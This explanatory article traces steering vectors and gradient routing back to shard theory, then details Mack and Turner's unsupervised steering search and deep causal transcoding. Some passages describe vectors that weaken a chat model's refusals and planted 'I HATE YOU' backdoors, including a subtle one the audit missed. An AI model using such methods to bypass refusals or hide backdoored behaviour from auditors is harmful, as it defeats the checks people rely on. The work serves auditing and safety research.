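# Unsupervised steering vectors, gradient routing and their debt to shard theory

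## Shard theory and the first steering vectors

Steering vectors and gradient routing are techniques for controlling a neural network by changing its internals. A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to the network's intermediate calculations while it runs, which changes its behaviour without retraining. Gradient routing is used during training, and lets a developer choose which parts of the network learn from which data. Both belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Some of the researchers behind them started from shard theory, a 2022 account of how training gives an agent its values, the things it pursues. The first steering experiments in this line, in 2023, were partly meant to test the theory. Steering has since become a separate research area, and it is no longer clear how much the methods owe to shard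 theory.

### What the theory claims

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started from reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal follows some actions and makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. They think human values form in much the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the reward centre in a person's brain. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person feels a lasting pull towards the friend's company, which is active when friends are around or in mind and mostly inactive at other times. This pull is an example of a shard, an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has strengthened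 and that is active in some contexts. Pope and Turner hold that a person's values are a large collection of shards.

In this example the person ends up caring about the friend, and reward is only what produced the caring. Turner made the same argument about machines in 2022. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At each press the robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates, but no update has strengthened computations aimed at the button, so Turner sees no particular reason for the robot to seize it. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward over the finished task if it could have only one, and he doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default.

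He limited the argument to one family of algorithms, model-free policy-gradient methods. In 2025 he added a correction because he had not taken into account that language models are trained on enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

For judging experiments, the theory comes down to four assumptions:

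1. An agent's decisions come from many influences, each active only in some contexts.
2. Reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and is not itself what the agent seeks.
3. An experimenter can separate these influences from one another inside the network.
4. A developer can choose the course of training so as to shape them.

The claim about training is close to the programme's stated purpose, which David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes as explaining the systematic relationship between an agent's schedule of reinforcement and the values it learns. Separability, assumption 3, is better thought of as a working assumption of the experimenters. The theory as Pope and Turner stated it would still hold if a network contained hundreds of context-dependent influences too tangled to separate. The experiments do need separability, because adding or removing a single influence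 only makes sense if it can be isolated from the rest.

### Chan's objections

Pope and Turner's essay appeared on 4 September 2022 and a critical summary by Lawrence Chan on 19 December, according to the *Shard Theory* index on the LessWrong forum. Chan, who was not a member of the group, counted nine theses, including assumptions 1, 2 and 4. Others are that the more goal-directed shards gradually take control of the agent, and that the values an agent learns depend little on the network's architecture. The experiments have little bearing on either claim. The separability of shards is not among the nine. Chan complained that nobody had a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a given network.

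His strongest objection is to the claim about reward. Training favours agents that score well. On a narrow task, many things correlate with reward, and an agent that pursues any one of them will do fine. As the range of tasks grows, fewer things correlate with reward on all of them, so an agent that aims at some representation of reward itself should begin to outperform agents that aim at an imperfect proxy. We should therefore expect more general systems to behave more as though reward were their goal.

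Turner replied in the comments that arguments of this kind prove too much. He imagined a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little about animals. The gunsmith reasons that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, because a wolf with a rifle would be far fitter than one without. He is right about the fitness, but no chain of mutations leads to the rifle. Similarly, an agent that sought reward might score highest, but we can conclude little from this until we know which changes training can reach from the network's current state. Turner added that any record of past rewards fits an enormous number of possible goals, and "get reward" is just the one that comes to mind most easily.

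The reply seems to show that "the agent will want reward" doesn't follow from "training favours high reward", but it doesn't establish what the agent will want instead. Chan was in any case willing to call reward-seeking a decent first approximation that breaks down in important ways, and Turner wrote in a 2025 note that the question depends on the evidence.

Chan also doubted assumption 4, and he had a small piece of evidence. He compared four tiny networks that had learned modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face) from the same data with the same settings, differing only in their random seed. They arrived at different internal solutions. If chance matters this much in a toy problem, a developer who controls only the data and the rewards may not control the outcome. However, arithmetic circuits are not values, and Chan thought the question should be settled by experiment.

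### Adding a vector to a running network

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream, computes something, and adds the result back. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

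Since the layers pass information along by addition, an experimenter can join in by adding something too. If h is the residual stream at some layer and v is a steering vector, the experimenter replaces h with

h + c · v

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The coefficient c sets the strength, and a negative c subtracts the vector.

The usual way to get v is contrastive extraction. The experimenter collects examples that show some behaviour and examples that do not, runs the model on both sets, records the activations (the network's intermediate values) at the same layer, and computes

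v = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

Features the two sets share, such as sentence length or general subject, should roughly cancel out, and what is left should reflect the behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues applied this method to Meta's Llama 2 Chat using many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers. They then added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Turner's group had first used a cruder version with a single pair of examples.

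### The mouse and the cheese

The first network the group tried moved a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads roughly for the top-right region instead. In early 2023, Turner, Peli Grietzer, Ulisse Mini and colleagues thought this might be a conflict between two shards, one for cheese and one for the corner.

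They first studied behaviour, using mazes with a fork where the mouse has to choose. They fitted a statistical model to 8,000 runs and checked it on 2,000 more. The model predicted the choice 83.3% of the time from four measures of distance, whereas always guessing "cheese" would have been right 69.1% of the time. One of the four, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, mattered even after the model accounted for the length of the path. Turner had predicted this from shard theory. An agent that only weighed delayed reward should care how far it has to walk, but not how near the cheese looks on the screen.

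This is perhaps only weak evidence for assumption 1. The maze network is convolutional, which means it passes information between neighbouring patches of an image, so closeness on the screen could matter for reasons unrelated to shards. Another of the four distances had the opposite effect from what the team expected, and they said they didn't understand why.

Then they took two copies of a maze, one with the cheese and one without, and placed the mouse at its starting square in both. The difference between the network's activations in the two cases, about halfway through its layers, was a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers. They subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. Across a hundred mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse move incoherently, so the effect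 was not just due to damaging the network.

The team first guessed that the vector represented something like a general motivation to get cheese, but their follow-up experiments cast doubt on this. Adding such a vector should have made the mouse more eager to reach the cheese, but it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also failed in another unless the cheese was in the same place or within a couple of squares of it. Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one particular spot. The steered mouse behaved just as it would have with no cheese there in some mazes, and slightly differently in others.

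The team also found eleven channels, out of 128 in the same layer, whose activity followed the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like a coarse map of the maze. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching place in the maze, most reliably towards the upper right. The team then replaced the activations in all eleven channels with those from other mazes. The mouse's action probabilities changed by 0.88% on average when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and by 1.26% when it was not. A larger change was expected when the positions differed, but Turner thought the difference was smaller than it should have been if the channels carried only the position of the cheese.

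One reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might simply hold the network's information about where the cheese is. The question bears directly on assumption 3. The team had isolated something that the decision depended on, but it is not clear that they had isolated a shard, which is supposed to turn information about the cheese's location into movement toward it. A follow-up by Turner seems somewhat closer to what the theory describes, because it shows two influences that an experimenter can adjust together. He computed a "top-right vector" which, when added, drew the mouse to the top-right corner in a range of mazes, and it could be combined with subtracting the cheese vector.

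Turner later wrote that he would not have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, but that he had not carefully worked out how much credit it deserved. He got the idea of taking a difference of activations from other researchers' work on "truth vectors".

### From mazes to GPT-2-XL

The first edit the team tried, the cheese vector, worked immediately. Turner conjectured that equally simple arithmetic might change what a language model values, and early in the project he put the probability at 60%.

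In a demonstration on GPT-2-XL, the group gave the model the word "Love" and recorded the residual stream just before the sixth layer, then did the same with "Hate". They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by five, and added the result at the first few token positions of a new prompt, "I hate you because". The model continued with an insult when unsteered, but called the other person wonderful when steered. Adding "Love" alone worked less well, and the group found that opposed pairs did less harm to the model's general abilities.

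Demonstrations like these are easy to cherry-pick, and the team said they had shown the best of three outputs. They also reported failures, including an hour-long unsuccessful search for a vector that would make the model speak French. The measurements are more persuasive. A "wedding" vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting text about weddings and no worse at predicting unrelated text. According to the *gpt2 steering paper announcement* on Turner's site, the model wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time when the vector was added at the best layer, and about 2% of the time without it. The paper that grew out of this work, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), extended the method, which needed one pair of prompts and no optimisation, to larger models, including LLaMA-3. It reported state-of-the-art results at shifting text from negative to positive sentiment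 and at making it less toxic.

These results provide less evidence about shard theory than the maze results do. GPT-2-XL was trained without reward, to predict the next token in ordinary text, so the experiments can't show whether reward builds shards or whether a developer could choose which ones it builds. They do support a version of assumption 3 that doesn't depend on shard theory, namely that some properties of a model's output correspond to directions in the residual stream that an experimenter can push along without severely disrupting the model's other behavior.

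There was also a practical problem, because the experimenters had chosen love, weddings and cheese before they computed anything. Contrastive extraction needs positive examples, and somebody has to know what the behaviour is to collect them. A developer who suspects that a model flatters its users can write flattering and unflattering answers and take the difference. But a model may also have learned behaviours that nobody has thought to look for, and for those there are no examples to average.

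## Finding steering vectors without labels

Andrew Mack proposed a way to search for such behaviours in April 2024, under Turner's mentorship in the MATS research programme. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) starts from the familiar problem that a language model may fail at a task with one wording of the prompt and succeed with another, so an evaluator who sees a failure can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the prompt was bad. A model may also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted through the training data and that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

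Mack's idea was to disturb the model's internals and read what it then writes. He called the problem "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", or MELBO, and people now use the name for his first method too. "Mechanistically" means by editing activations or weights rather than searching for prompts. An experimenter can apply the same edit to other prompts to check whether it brings out a consistent behaviour or only one strange answer. Mack also hoped that a large enough set of edits would cover behaviours nobody had anticipated. He suggested that a developer could store the edits and raise an alarm if a deployed model's activations resembled one of them, but he did not test this. Other writers had described a language model's different modes as shards, among other things, and Mack chose "latent behaviors" as a neutral term.

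### The search

The method looks for a vector that, when added at an early layer (the source layer), changes the activations at a later layer (the target layer) as much as possible. In Mack's rough picture of how a transformer writes, the early layers compute simple meaningful features, the middle layers turn these into something like a plan, and the last layers turn the plan into words. If that is right, adding a vector at an early layer could change the plan, and a large change at a later layer would be a sign that it had.

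The search needs a prompt but no answer. Mack first runs the model normally on the prompt and records the residual stream at the target layer. He then adds a random vector of fixed length at the source layer, at every token position, runs the model again and measures how much the activations at the target layer change. Backpropagation, normally used to work out how to adjust a network's weights, is used here to work out how to adjust the vector to increase that change, while the weights stay frozen. After many small adjustments the vector settles, and Mack adds it to the model and reads the text the model generates.

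Mack and Turner write the optimisation problem for a vector θ as

maximise Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖^p )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R

The index i runs over the prompts and t over the chosen token positions in each prompt. Zᵢₜ(θ) is the residual stream at the target layer for prompt i and position t when θ is added at the source layer, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the residual stream there without θ. The double bars denote the ordinary length of a vector. θ is fixed at length R because otherwise the search could raise the score just by making θ longer.

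The exponent p controls whether the search favors vectors that change many token positions or a few. Suppose a prompt has two positions. One candidate vector moves the target activations by 3 at both, and another moves them by 4 at one and by 1 at the other. With p = 2, the first scores 9 + 9 = 18 and the second 16 + 1 = 17, so the first wins. With p = 4, the scores are 162 and 257, so the second wins. Mack's default is p = 2, and he suggests p = 4 for concentrating the change on a few positions. At higher values of p, his vectors tended either to do nothing meaningful or to produce gibberish.

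The other exponent, q, helps gradient ascent get started. A random starting vector barely moves the target layer. If the movement is 0.1, its fourth power is 0.0001, which leaves gradient ascent almost no slope to climb. Setting q equal to p takes the corresponding root and restores the slope. With one prompt, this doesn't change which vector is best, because a larger sum always has a larger root. With several prompts it can, because a single prompt with a huge change is less able to dominate the total. Mack used either q = 1 or q = p.

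He usually counted all the token positions in the prompt, but in some experiments he found it useful to count only the last few, such as those in the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat model. This directs the search towards the point where the model is about to answer.

The objective has many local peaks, and the one gradient ascent reaches depends on where it starts. This is useful here, unlike in most optimisation problems, because different random starts can end at different peaks, which Mack hoped would correspond to different behaviours.

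Nothing guarantees this, however, and several starts may end at much the same vector. Mack therefore often trained the vectors one after another and required each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones, which he found especially helpful with larger models. The constraint applies only at the source layer, so two orthogonal vectors can still have similar effects at later layers. The changes that two vectors from his largest experiment produced at the target layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and 1 the same direction. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a follow-up project, later reported a more extreme case.

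The remaining settings are R and the two layers. By default, Mack suggests adding the vector at layer 8 and measuring its effect eight layers before the end, which is layer 16 in a 24-layer model. He described these defaults as his subjective impression of what works.

### Choosing the strength

In most of Mack's examples, some intermediate "Goldilocks" value of R made the model write fluent text that clearly differed from its usual answer. Before trying the method, he had worried that no such value would exist, and that the vector would do nothing until R was large enough to reduce the output to gibberish.

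When Mack added a random vector of the same length as a learned one, the model typically only reworded its usual answer, if the answer changed at all. He also had the impression that random vectors would not work at any other length.

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces explains some of this. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the later layers respond strongly to one direction. A random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, along that direction. At R = 10, the component is about 0.16, compared with 10 for a vector aligned with the direction. A random vector would need a length of about 640 to match that, and nearly all of its length would lie in other directions, where it would probably ruin the generated text. The network may well respond to thousands of directions, but a random vector typically has only a small component along each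 of them.

The other part of Mack's explanation is that networks damp small random disturbances, a property called noise stability that earlier researchers had measured in image classifiers. If later layers absorb most disturbances, a vector of modest length that they don't absorb must point in a direction that matters to the network's computation. Mack did not test this hypothesis extensively, but he suggested checking whether the method works better on networks trained with more random noise. His later work replaced the explanation with another. Results from the maze network are also a reason for some caution about generalising, since random vectors about as large as the cheese vector did make the mouse move incoherently.

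Mack also tried a shortcut that doesn't require a long search. He computed the directions in which a vanishingly small push most changes the target layer of a small model. None of those he examined did anything interesting at any strength, and he concluded that the full optimisation was needed. That conclusion now looks doubtful, because Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, later obtained useful steering vectors from this kind of linear approximation.

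Mack had no formula for choosing R. He suggested a range from 0.1 to 10 and chose by trying values and reading the output. He thought a smaller R, with more computing time spent on finding different peaks, should give more meaningful vectors, and that a larger R would give more varied but less meaningful ones. An auditor would need a way to choose R without knowing in advance what a good result looks like. Mack wanted numerical measures of how varied and fluent the steered texts are, so that people would only have to read the most promising ones, but he had not yet built any.

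### The Minecraft vector

The largest model Mack used was Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat, which has 14 billion parameters. He trained 32 orthogonal vectors on a single prompt that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only made the model reword its refusal. Mack and Turner singled out four as interesting.

Two of the four vectors made the model treat the request as a question about a game, one about the video game Minecraft and the other about the tabletop role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. The other two weakened the model's refusals well beyond the training prompt, and subtracting them made it refuse some harmless requests.

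A vector trained on one prompt might produce a striking answer to that prompt but have no consistent effect on others. To check this, Mack asked the model other questions that a Minecraft player would understand differently from everyone else. When asked how to tame a cat, the unsteered model advised patience and treats, while the model with the Minecraft vector explained that in Minecraft you feed the cat raw fish. The steered model also gave Minecraft answers about taming wolves and mining for diamonds. When Mack asked whether there was a diamond in the box, without having mentioned any box, the steered model first said that it was a text-based AI with no access to particular boxes, then explained where diamonds turn up "in the game world".

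These questions had nothing to do with the original request, so the vector seems to have captured a general Minecraft context. But it also damaged some of the model's knowledge of the game. The steered model recommended raw fish for taming a wolf, which doesn't work, while the unsteered model correctly recommended bones when Mack asked it explicitly about wolves in Minecraft.

The Dungeons & Dragons vector also carried over to other questions. When asked about the box, the steered model said there was a small diamond inside, worth ten gold pieces. When Mack asked how to become invisible, it offered spells and potions from Dungeons & Dragons, then options from three other role-playing games. Mack describes this vector as making the model always answer in the context of Dungeons & Dragons, but "tabletop role-playing games" may be a more accurate name. Without labels, the outputs are the only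 information about what a vector stands for, so naming it after reading a handful of them involves some guesswork.

Mack later discovered that he had used a non-standard chat format with this model. When he began repeating the experiment in the standard format, two of the first four vectors reproduced behaviours from the original run, including the Minecraft context. This is fairly reassuring, since the behaviours reappeared in a new search with a different prompt format.

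For shard theory, the experiment bears mainly on assumption 3, that an experimenter can separate influences inside the network. One direction made the model answer several questions in a coherent way that nobody had specified beforehand. But the model doesn't pursue a Minecraft context, so calling it a value would be a stretch.

### Planted backdoors

Mack had no list of the model's hidden behaviours to compare with the Minecraft vector results. In his next experiment he planted the behaviours himself, so he had such a list. He used two versions of a smaller model, Qwen-1.8B. The Base version was trained only to continue text, and the Chat version was trained further to converse.

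He trained both on problems such as "a = 5+6, b = 7+2. What is a*b?" For most numbers, they learned to work out a and b and then multiply, showing each step. But they learned to declare their love of cheese when the first sum was 0+0, and to write "I HATE YOU" over and over when it was 0+1. Mack borrowed the second behaviour from earlier research on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately hidden behaviours.

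He then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on each model, using one ordinary prompt that contained neither trigger. Eight of the 200 vectors brought out a planted behaviour. On the Base model, three brought out "I HATE YOU" and two brought out the cheese. On the Chat model, two brought out "I HATE YOU" and one brought out the cheese.

Most earlier work on backdoors assumed that the defender already knows what the bad behaviour is, and so can train it away or try to work out what triggers it. Mack argued that this assumption is weak if the backdoor is meant to represent deception by a very capable AI, which could choose behaviours its overseers had never thought of. It is also weak for ordinary sabotage, since there may be many rare bad behaviours that safety training misses. His own search doesn't use any description of the behaviour or the trigger. It doesn't identify the trigger, however, so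 an auditor would learn that the model can write "I HATE YOU" but not when it does.

Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the normal step-by-step answer. Some mixed the arithmetic with another subject. One response treated the numbers as information about two suspects in a mystery, and others brought in geometry, botany or street directions. With one vector, the Base model did the first two sums and then repeated "I love this product!" Mack suggested that this was the cheese behaviour partly appearing, and that such mixtures could give an auditor hints about a backdoor that no vector fully brings out. His reading is plausible, but he already knew about the cheese behaviour. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick this response out from the other odd ones.

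He also tuned the settings by hand while knowing what he had planted. He could have kept adjusting them until the expected behaviour appeared, whereas a real auditor wouldn't know when to stop. The same settings worked on both models, which makes it a little less likely that the result depended on lucky tuning.

Mack then tried a subtler backdoor on the same task and never found it. If the first sum was 4+2, the model would multiply instead of add when working out a and b. It would write a = 4+2 = 8 instead of 6, and continue in the usual format. He tried a range of settings on both Base and Chat models, using steering vectors and the more flexible adapters described below.

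The objective may be part of the reason, since it rewards large changes at the target layer, and a switch from arithmetic to insults is presumably a much larger change than a wrong number in an otherwise normal line. It may also be that no single vector added at every position can trigger the swap. Mack's experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. He thought this kind of backdoor was closer to the ones people worry about most, such as a vulnerability hidden in computer code that otherwise looks fine. For now, an auditor who runs this search and finds nothing has learned little about whether the model is safe.

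### Step-by-step arithmetic

Telling a language model to reason step by step often helps it solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. People discovered this by experimenting with prompts, and Mack wanted to know whether his search could also have found it.

He used Qwen-1.8B Base, this time without backdoors. The prompt contained an example problem with only its final answer, "The answer is 80", followed by a new problem of the same type. The example led the model to answer immediately, and its accuracy was only 11% on other problems with the same layout but different numbers.

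Mack trained 32 vectors on this one prompt, and 7 of them made the model reason step by step. With one of those seven applied, the model's accuracy on the other problems rose to 63%.

The objective rewards only a large change at the target layer and has no term for correct answers or arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability to multiply. This makes the result stronger than the Minecraft one, as does having a number that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text. *Power Steering* reports a later replication that used the linear approximation on the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base and raised accuracy from 6% to 90%.

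The steered model's behaviour was still inconsistent. On the training prompt, it first wrote 80, copying the answer from the example. It then offered to explain how to arrive at this answer, but worked through the steps and reached 99, the correct answer. On other problems, the same vector produced a much shorter calculation on a single line.

### Adapters

A steering vector adds the same vector to the model's activations at every token position. Some behaviours might need different changes at different positions, depending on what the model is processing there. Mack therefore tried a more flexible edit, an unsupervised adapter.

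Each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP. It computes a list of hidden activations x, multiplies them by a matrix of output weights W, and adds the result to the residual stream. In Mack and Turner's method, the adapter replaces W at the source layer with

W′ = W + R · B Aᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices whose columns all have length 1. In the simplest case each has one column, a and b, and the edit adds R · (a·x) · b to the residual stream. This is a steering vector in the direction b, with a strength that depends on how far the hidden activations point along a. With more columns, the edit is a sum of several such terms. The search trains A and B on the same objective as before.

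One adapter, trained on an arithmetic prompt without a solved example, made Qwen-1.8B Base reply in Portuguese. The model also replied in Portuguese on other problems, but its mathematics was wrong. For a = 1+2 and b = 5+3, it applied an invented formula and got −24 instead of the product, 24. For a = 3+3 and b = 9+1, it gave 12 instead of 60. For a = 2+8 and b = 8+3, it stated that multiplying means adding and gave 10 instead of 110. Its mistakes differed from problem to problem, so it had not switched to another consistent rule.

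Mack's preliminary impression was that adapters generalise less well than vectors, which didn't surprise him much. An adapter has many more parameters, so it has more ways to produce a large change on one prompt that doesn't carry over to others. He suggested training on several prompts at once and rewarding edits that move the target layer's activations in the same direction for all of them. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a later paper that also searched with adapters, could reproduce only about a quarter of the behaviours it found with plain vectors.

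### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Mack's search wasn't the only way to find meaningful directions without labels. In 2023 researchers had begun using sparse autoencoders for this on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, and rewrites each activation vector h as a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

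Training the dictionary rewards weighted sums of its directions that come close to h and penalises using many directions at once, so most of the weights f are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each direction then stands for one recognisable feature, such as a topic or a tone.

A sparse autoencoder keeps a direction if it helps to describe the activations that occur when the model reads ordinary text, whereas Mack's search keeps a direction if a push along it has an unusually large effect on later layers. Mack and Turner state this as the principle that "high-impact features are structurally important". If a push along a direction has a large effect for its length, later computations must use that direction.

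In practice, a sparse autoencoder needs a large dataset, because a feature has to appear often enough to be included in the dictionary. Mack's search can work from a single prompt. It should also be better at finding features that matter only in unusual situations. An autoencoder can leave out a feature that never appears in its training text without losing accuracy, whereas Mack's method searches for large effects regardless of how common they are. It found the planted backdoors from a prompt that did not trigger them.

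Mack raised a possible objection to this. Even on ordinary text, a model may compute features that track whether the input is unusual, and a sparse autoencoder could pick those up. He thought this plausible and said it needed experiments. Either way, he saw the methods as complementary, with autoencoders providing a broad catalogue of features and his search examining a few high-stakes prompts closely. If autoencoders found everything his search found, he would count that as reassuring evidence about their coverage. He also thought researchers could run the unsupervised search on a few prompts to see what can be steered, then collect labelled examples for contrastive extraction of the behaviours that seem worth the effort.

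However, the principle about large effects may claim too much. If pushing the activations along some direction changes the output, then later layers respond to that direction, but earlier layers may never produce it. The vector may put the network into a state that no real text would cause, in which case the model may not show the resulting behaviour without steering.

Turner hoped that the large majority of the behaviours were natural, and he wanted someone to measure how many were. He pointed out that researchers can optimise an input until even an untrained network outputs a chosen fact, so getting a model to produce a specified behaviour proves very little. Mack's objective doesn't specify any behaviour, which makes it harder for the search to introduce one. Turner's other reason for hope was the backdoor experiment, where the model was known to have the behaviours because Mack had trained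 them into it.

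## Deep causal transcoding

In his April 2024 search, Mack trained many of his vectors one after another and chose their strength R by reading the steered text. *Deep Causal Transcoding* (Mack and Turner, 2024), published that December, returns to both problems. It fits a small network, called a deep causal transcoder (DCT), to the whole relationship between the vector added at the source layer and the resulting change at the target layer, whereas the earlier search only looked for large changes. Mack then uses some of the network's weights as steering vectors.

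### From the source layer to the target layer

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector θ to the residual stream at the source layer, and let Δ(θ) be the resulting change at the target layer, averaged over token positions and a small set of prompts. If the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per position, Δ maps one list of 4,096 numbers to another.

This function could be extremely complicated, since there are usually ten layers in between. Mack's hypothesis is that a sum of simple circuits describes most of it. As an example he imagines a circuit for refusing requests. One layer writes "this request is harmful" along some direction in the residual stream. A later layer reads that direction and, if the signal is strong enough, writes "refuse" along another direction. A backdoor might work in a similar way, with "the trigger is present" going in and the planted behaviour coming out. If m circuits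 like this account for most of the response, then

Δ(Rθ) = f₁(v₁·θ) u₁ + f₂(v₂·θ) u₂ + … + fₘ(vₘ·θ) uₘ + error

As before, θ has length 1 and R sets the strength. Each circuit reads how far θ points along its input direction v, passes that number through a gate f, and writes the result along its output direction u. The error term covers computations that don't break down into one reading step and one writing step.

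Mack calls this the principle that "persistent shallow circuits are important", and it replaces his April principle that directions with a large effect must matter to the network. The new claim is stronger because it implies that the direction of the change at the target layer is meaningful, as well as its size.

A circuit of this kind looks a little like a shard, since it responds to one sort of situation and pushes towards one sort of action. But Mack's hypothesis doesn't involve reward, and it would also apply to a circuit that recognises French. For shard theory, the hypothesis is best read as a more exact version of assumption 3, separability.

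Mack gave two reasons for leaving many layers between source and target. A deep slice of the network contains more complete circuits, and it gives random disturbances more layers in which to fade. He also thought the slice could be too deep, because the network might erase a direction and reuse it for something else, and because more of the response might come from long computations that no sum of shallow circuits can describe.

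Depth may not be so important. Bushnaq and colleagues had earlier tried to find features in language models from the derivatives between neighbouring layers, with less success than similar methods had in image generators. Mack noted that they had used a shallow slice. One of the group replied in the comments that they had also tried the derivatives from every layer to the final one, which had changed the results little.

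### Matching derivatives

The DCT has the same form as the hypothesis, except that all its gates are the same function σ:

Δ̂(θ) = α₁σ(v₁·θ) u₁ + α₂σ(v₂·θ) u₂ + … + αₘσ(vₘ·θ) uₘ

Every v and u has length 1, and α sets the strength of each term. This is a neural network with one hidden layer of m units. Its input directions, the v's, are the steering vectors.

The ordinary way to train such a network would be to add many random vectors at the source layer, record the effects at the target layer, and adjust the weights until the predictions match. But most of these trials would provide almost no information about the circuits, because a random vector has only a small component along any particular v.

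Mack uses derivatives instead. The first derivatives of Δ at θ = 0 form a matrix called the Jacobian, whose entries give the rate at which each number at the target layer changes as each number in θ increases. The second derivatives, which describe how those rates themselves change, form a three-dimensional table called the Hessian. There are larger tables for the third derivatives, the fourth, and so on. Together they determine Δ near zero, in the same way that a Taylor series determines an ordinary function. Writing Tₖ for the table of k-th derivatives of Δ and T̂ₖ for the corresponding table of the DCT, the loss is

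L = Σₖ (1/k!) ‖RᵏTₖ − T̂ₖ‖²

where k runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. Halving R halves the first derivatives in this formula, quarters the second and divides the third by eight. R therefore controls how much the higher derivatives count.

This loss is infeasible to compute directly because, with 4,096 dimensions, the Hessian alone has about 69 billion entries. Mack considers three choices of σ that avoid the need to write out such tables.

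### The linear version

If σ(x) = x, the DCT's derivatives beyond the first are zero, so training can match only the Jacobian. The standard tool for this is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of terms α u vᵀ, where the u's are orthogonal to one another, as are the v's.

The v's are the right singular vectors and the u's are the left singular vectors. Mack's Algorithm 1 swaps the two names, so anyone who implemented it literally would steer with the output directions. The faster variant that follows it has the names right.

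The SVD recovers the true circuits if their input directions are exactly orthogonal, their output directions are too, and no two circuits are equally strong. When the strengths are well separated, small errors in the Jacobian have little effect on the result. But real features probably aren't orthogonal. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and many researchers think language models represent far more features than that by using overlapping directions.

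A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and there are two circuits of equal strength, with input directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their output directions, u₁ and u₂, are orthogonal. The Jacobian is u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, and its right singular vectors are

(0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89)

These are the sum and the difference of v₁ and v₂, rescaled to length 1, and neither is a true input direction. Steering with (0.89, 0.45) would activate both circuits equally. The SVD's two terms add up to exactly the same matrix as the true circuits do, so the Jacobian doesn't contain enough information to distinguish the two descriptions. The SVD returns the one whose directions are at right angles.

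Mack also tried a variant that takes less compute. He computed the Jacobian for only 32 random combinations of the target layer's activations and used its right singular vectors. This "projected" version can find at most 32 useful directions. He used it as the starting point for the quadratic and exponential versions.

### The quadratic version

If σ(x) = x², the DCT can only match the Hessian. This is more informative, as the same example shows. Suppose both gates curve by the same amount, so that the second-order part of the response is

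(v₁·θ)² u₁ + (v₂·θ)² u₂

Now consider the response along some mixture of the outputs, a·u₁ + b·u₂. It is a(v₁·θ)² + b(v₂·θ)², which corresponds to the matrix

a·v₁v₁ᵀ + b·v₂v₂ᵀ

The determinant of this matrix is 0.64ab, which is zero only when a or b is zero. A zero determinant means that the response depends on a single input direction, so u₁ and u₂ are the only outputs with this property, and their input directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The mixture that the SVD proposed, with a = b = 0.71, has a determinant of 0.32, so its response depends on more than one input direction. Only the sign remains ambiguous. A vector v and its opposite −v give the same square, so an experimenter has to try both.

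In general, the task is to write the Hessian as a sum of terms in which the entry at position (i, j, k) is α uᵢvⱼvₖ. Finding the best such sum is intractable in the worst case, but some algorithms have guarantees when the directions don't overlap too much, a condition called incoherence. The most powerful one Mack discusses can recover roughly d^1.5 random directions in d dimensions, or about 260,000 when d is 4,096, but its running time grows roughly as d^6, which makes it too slow to use here.

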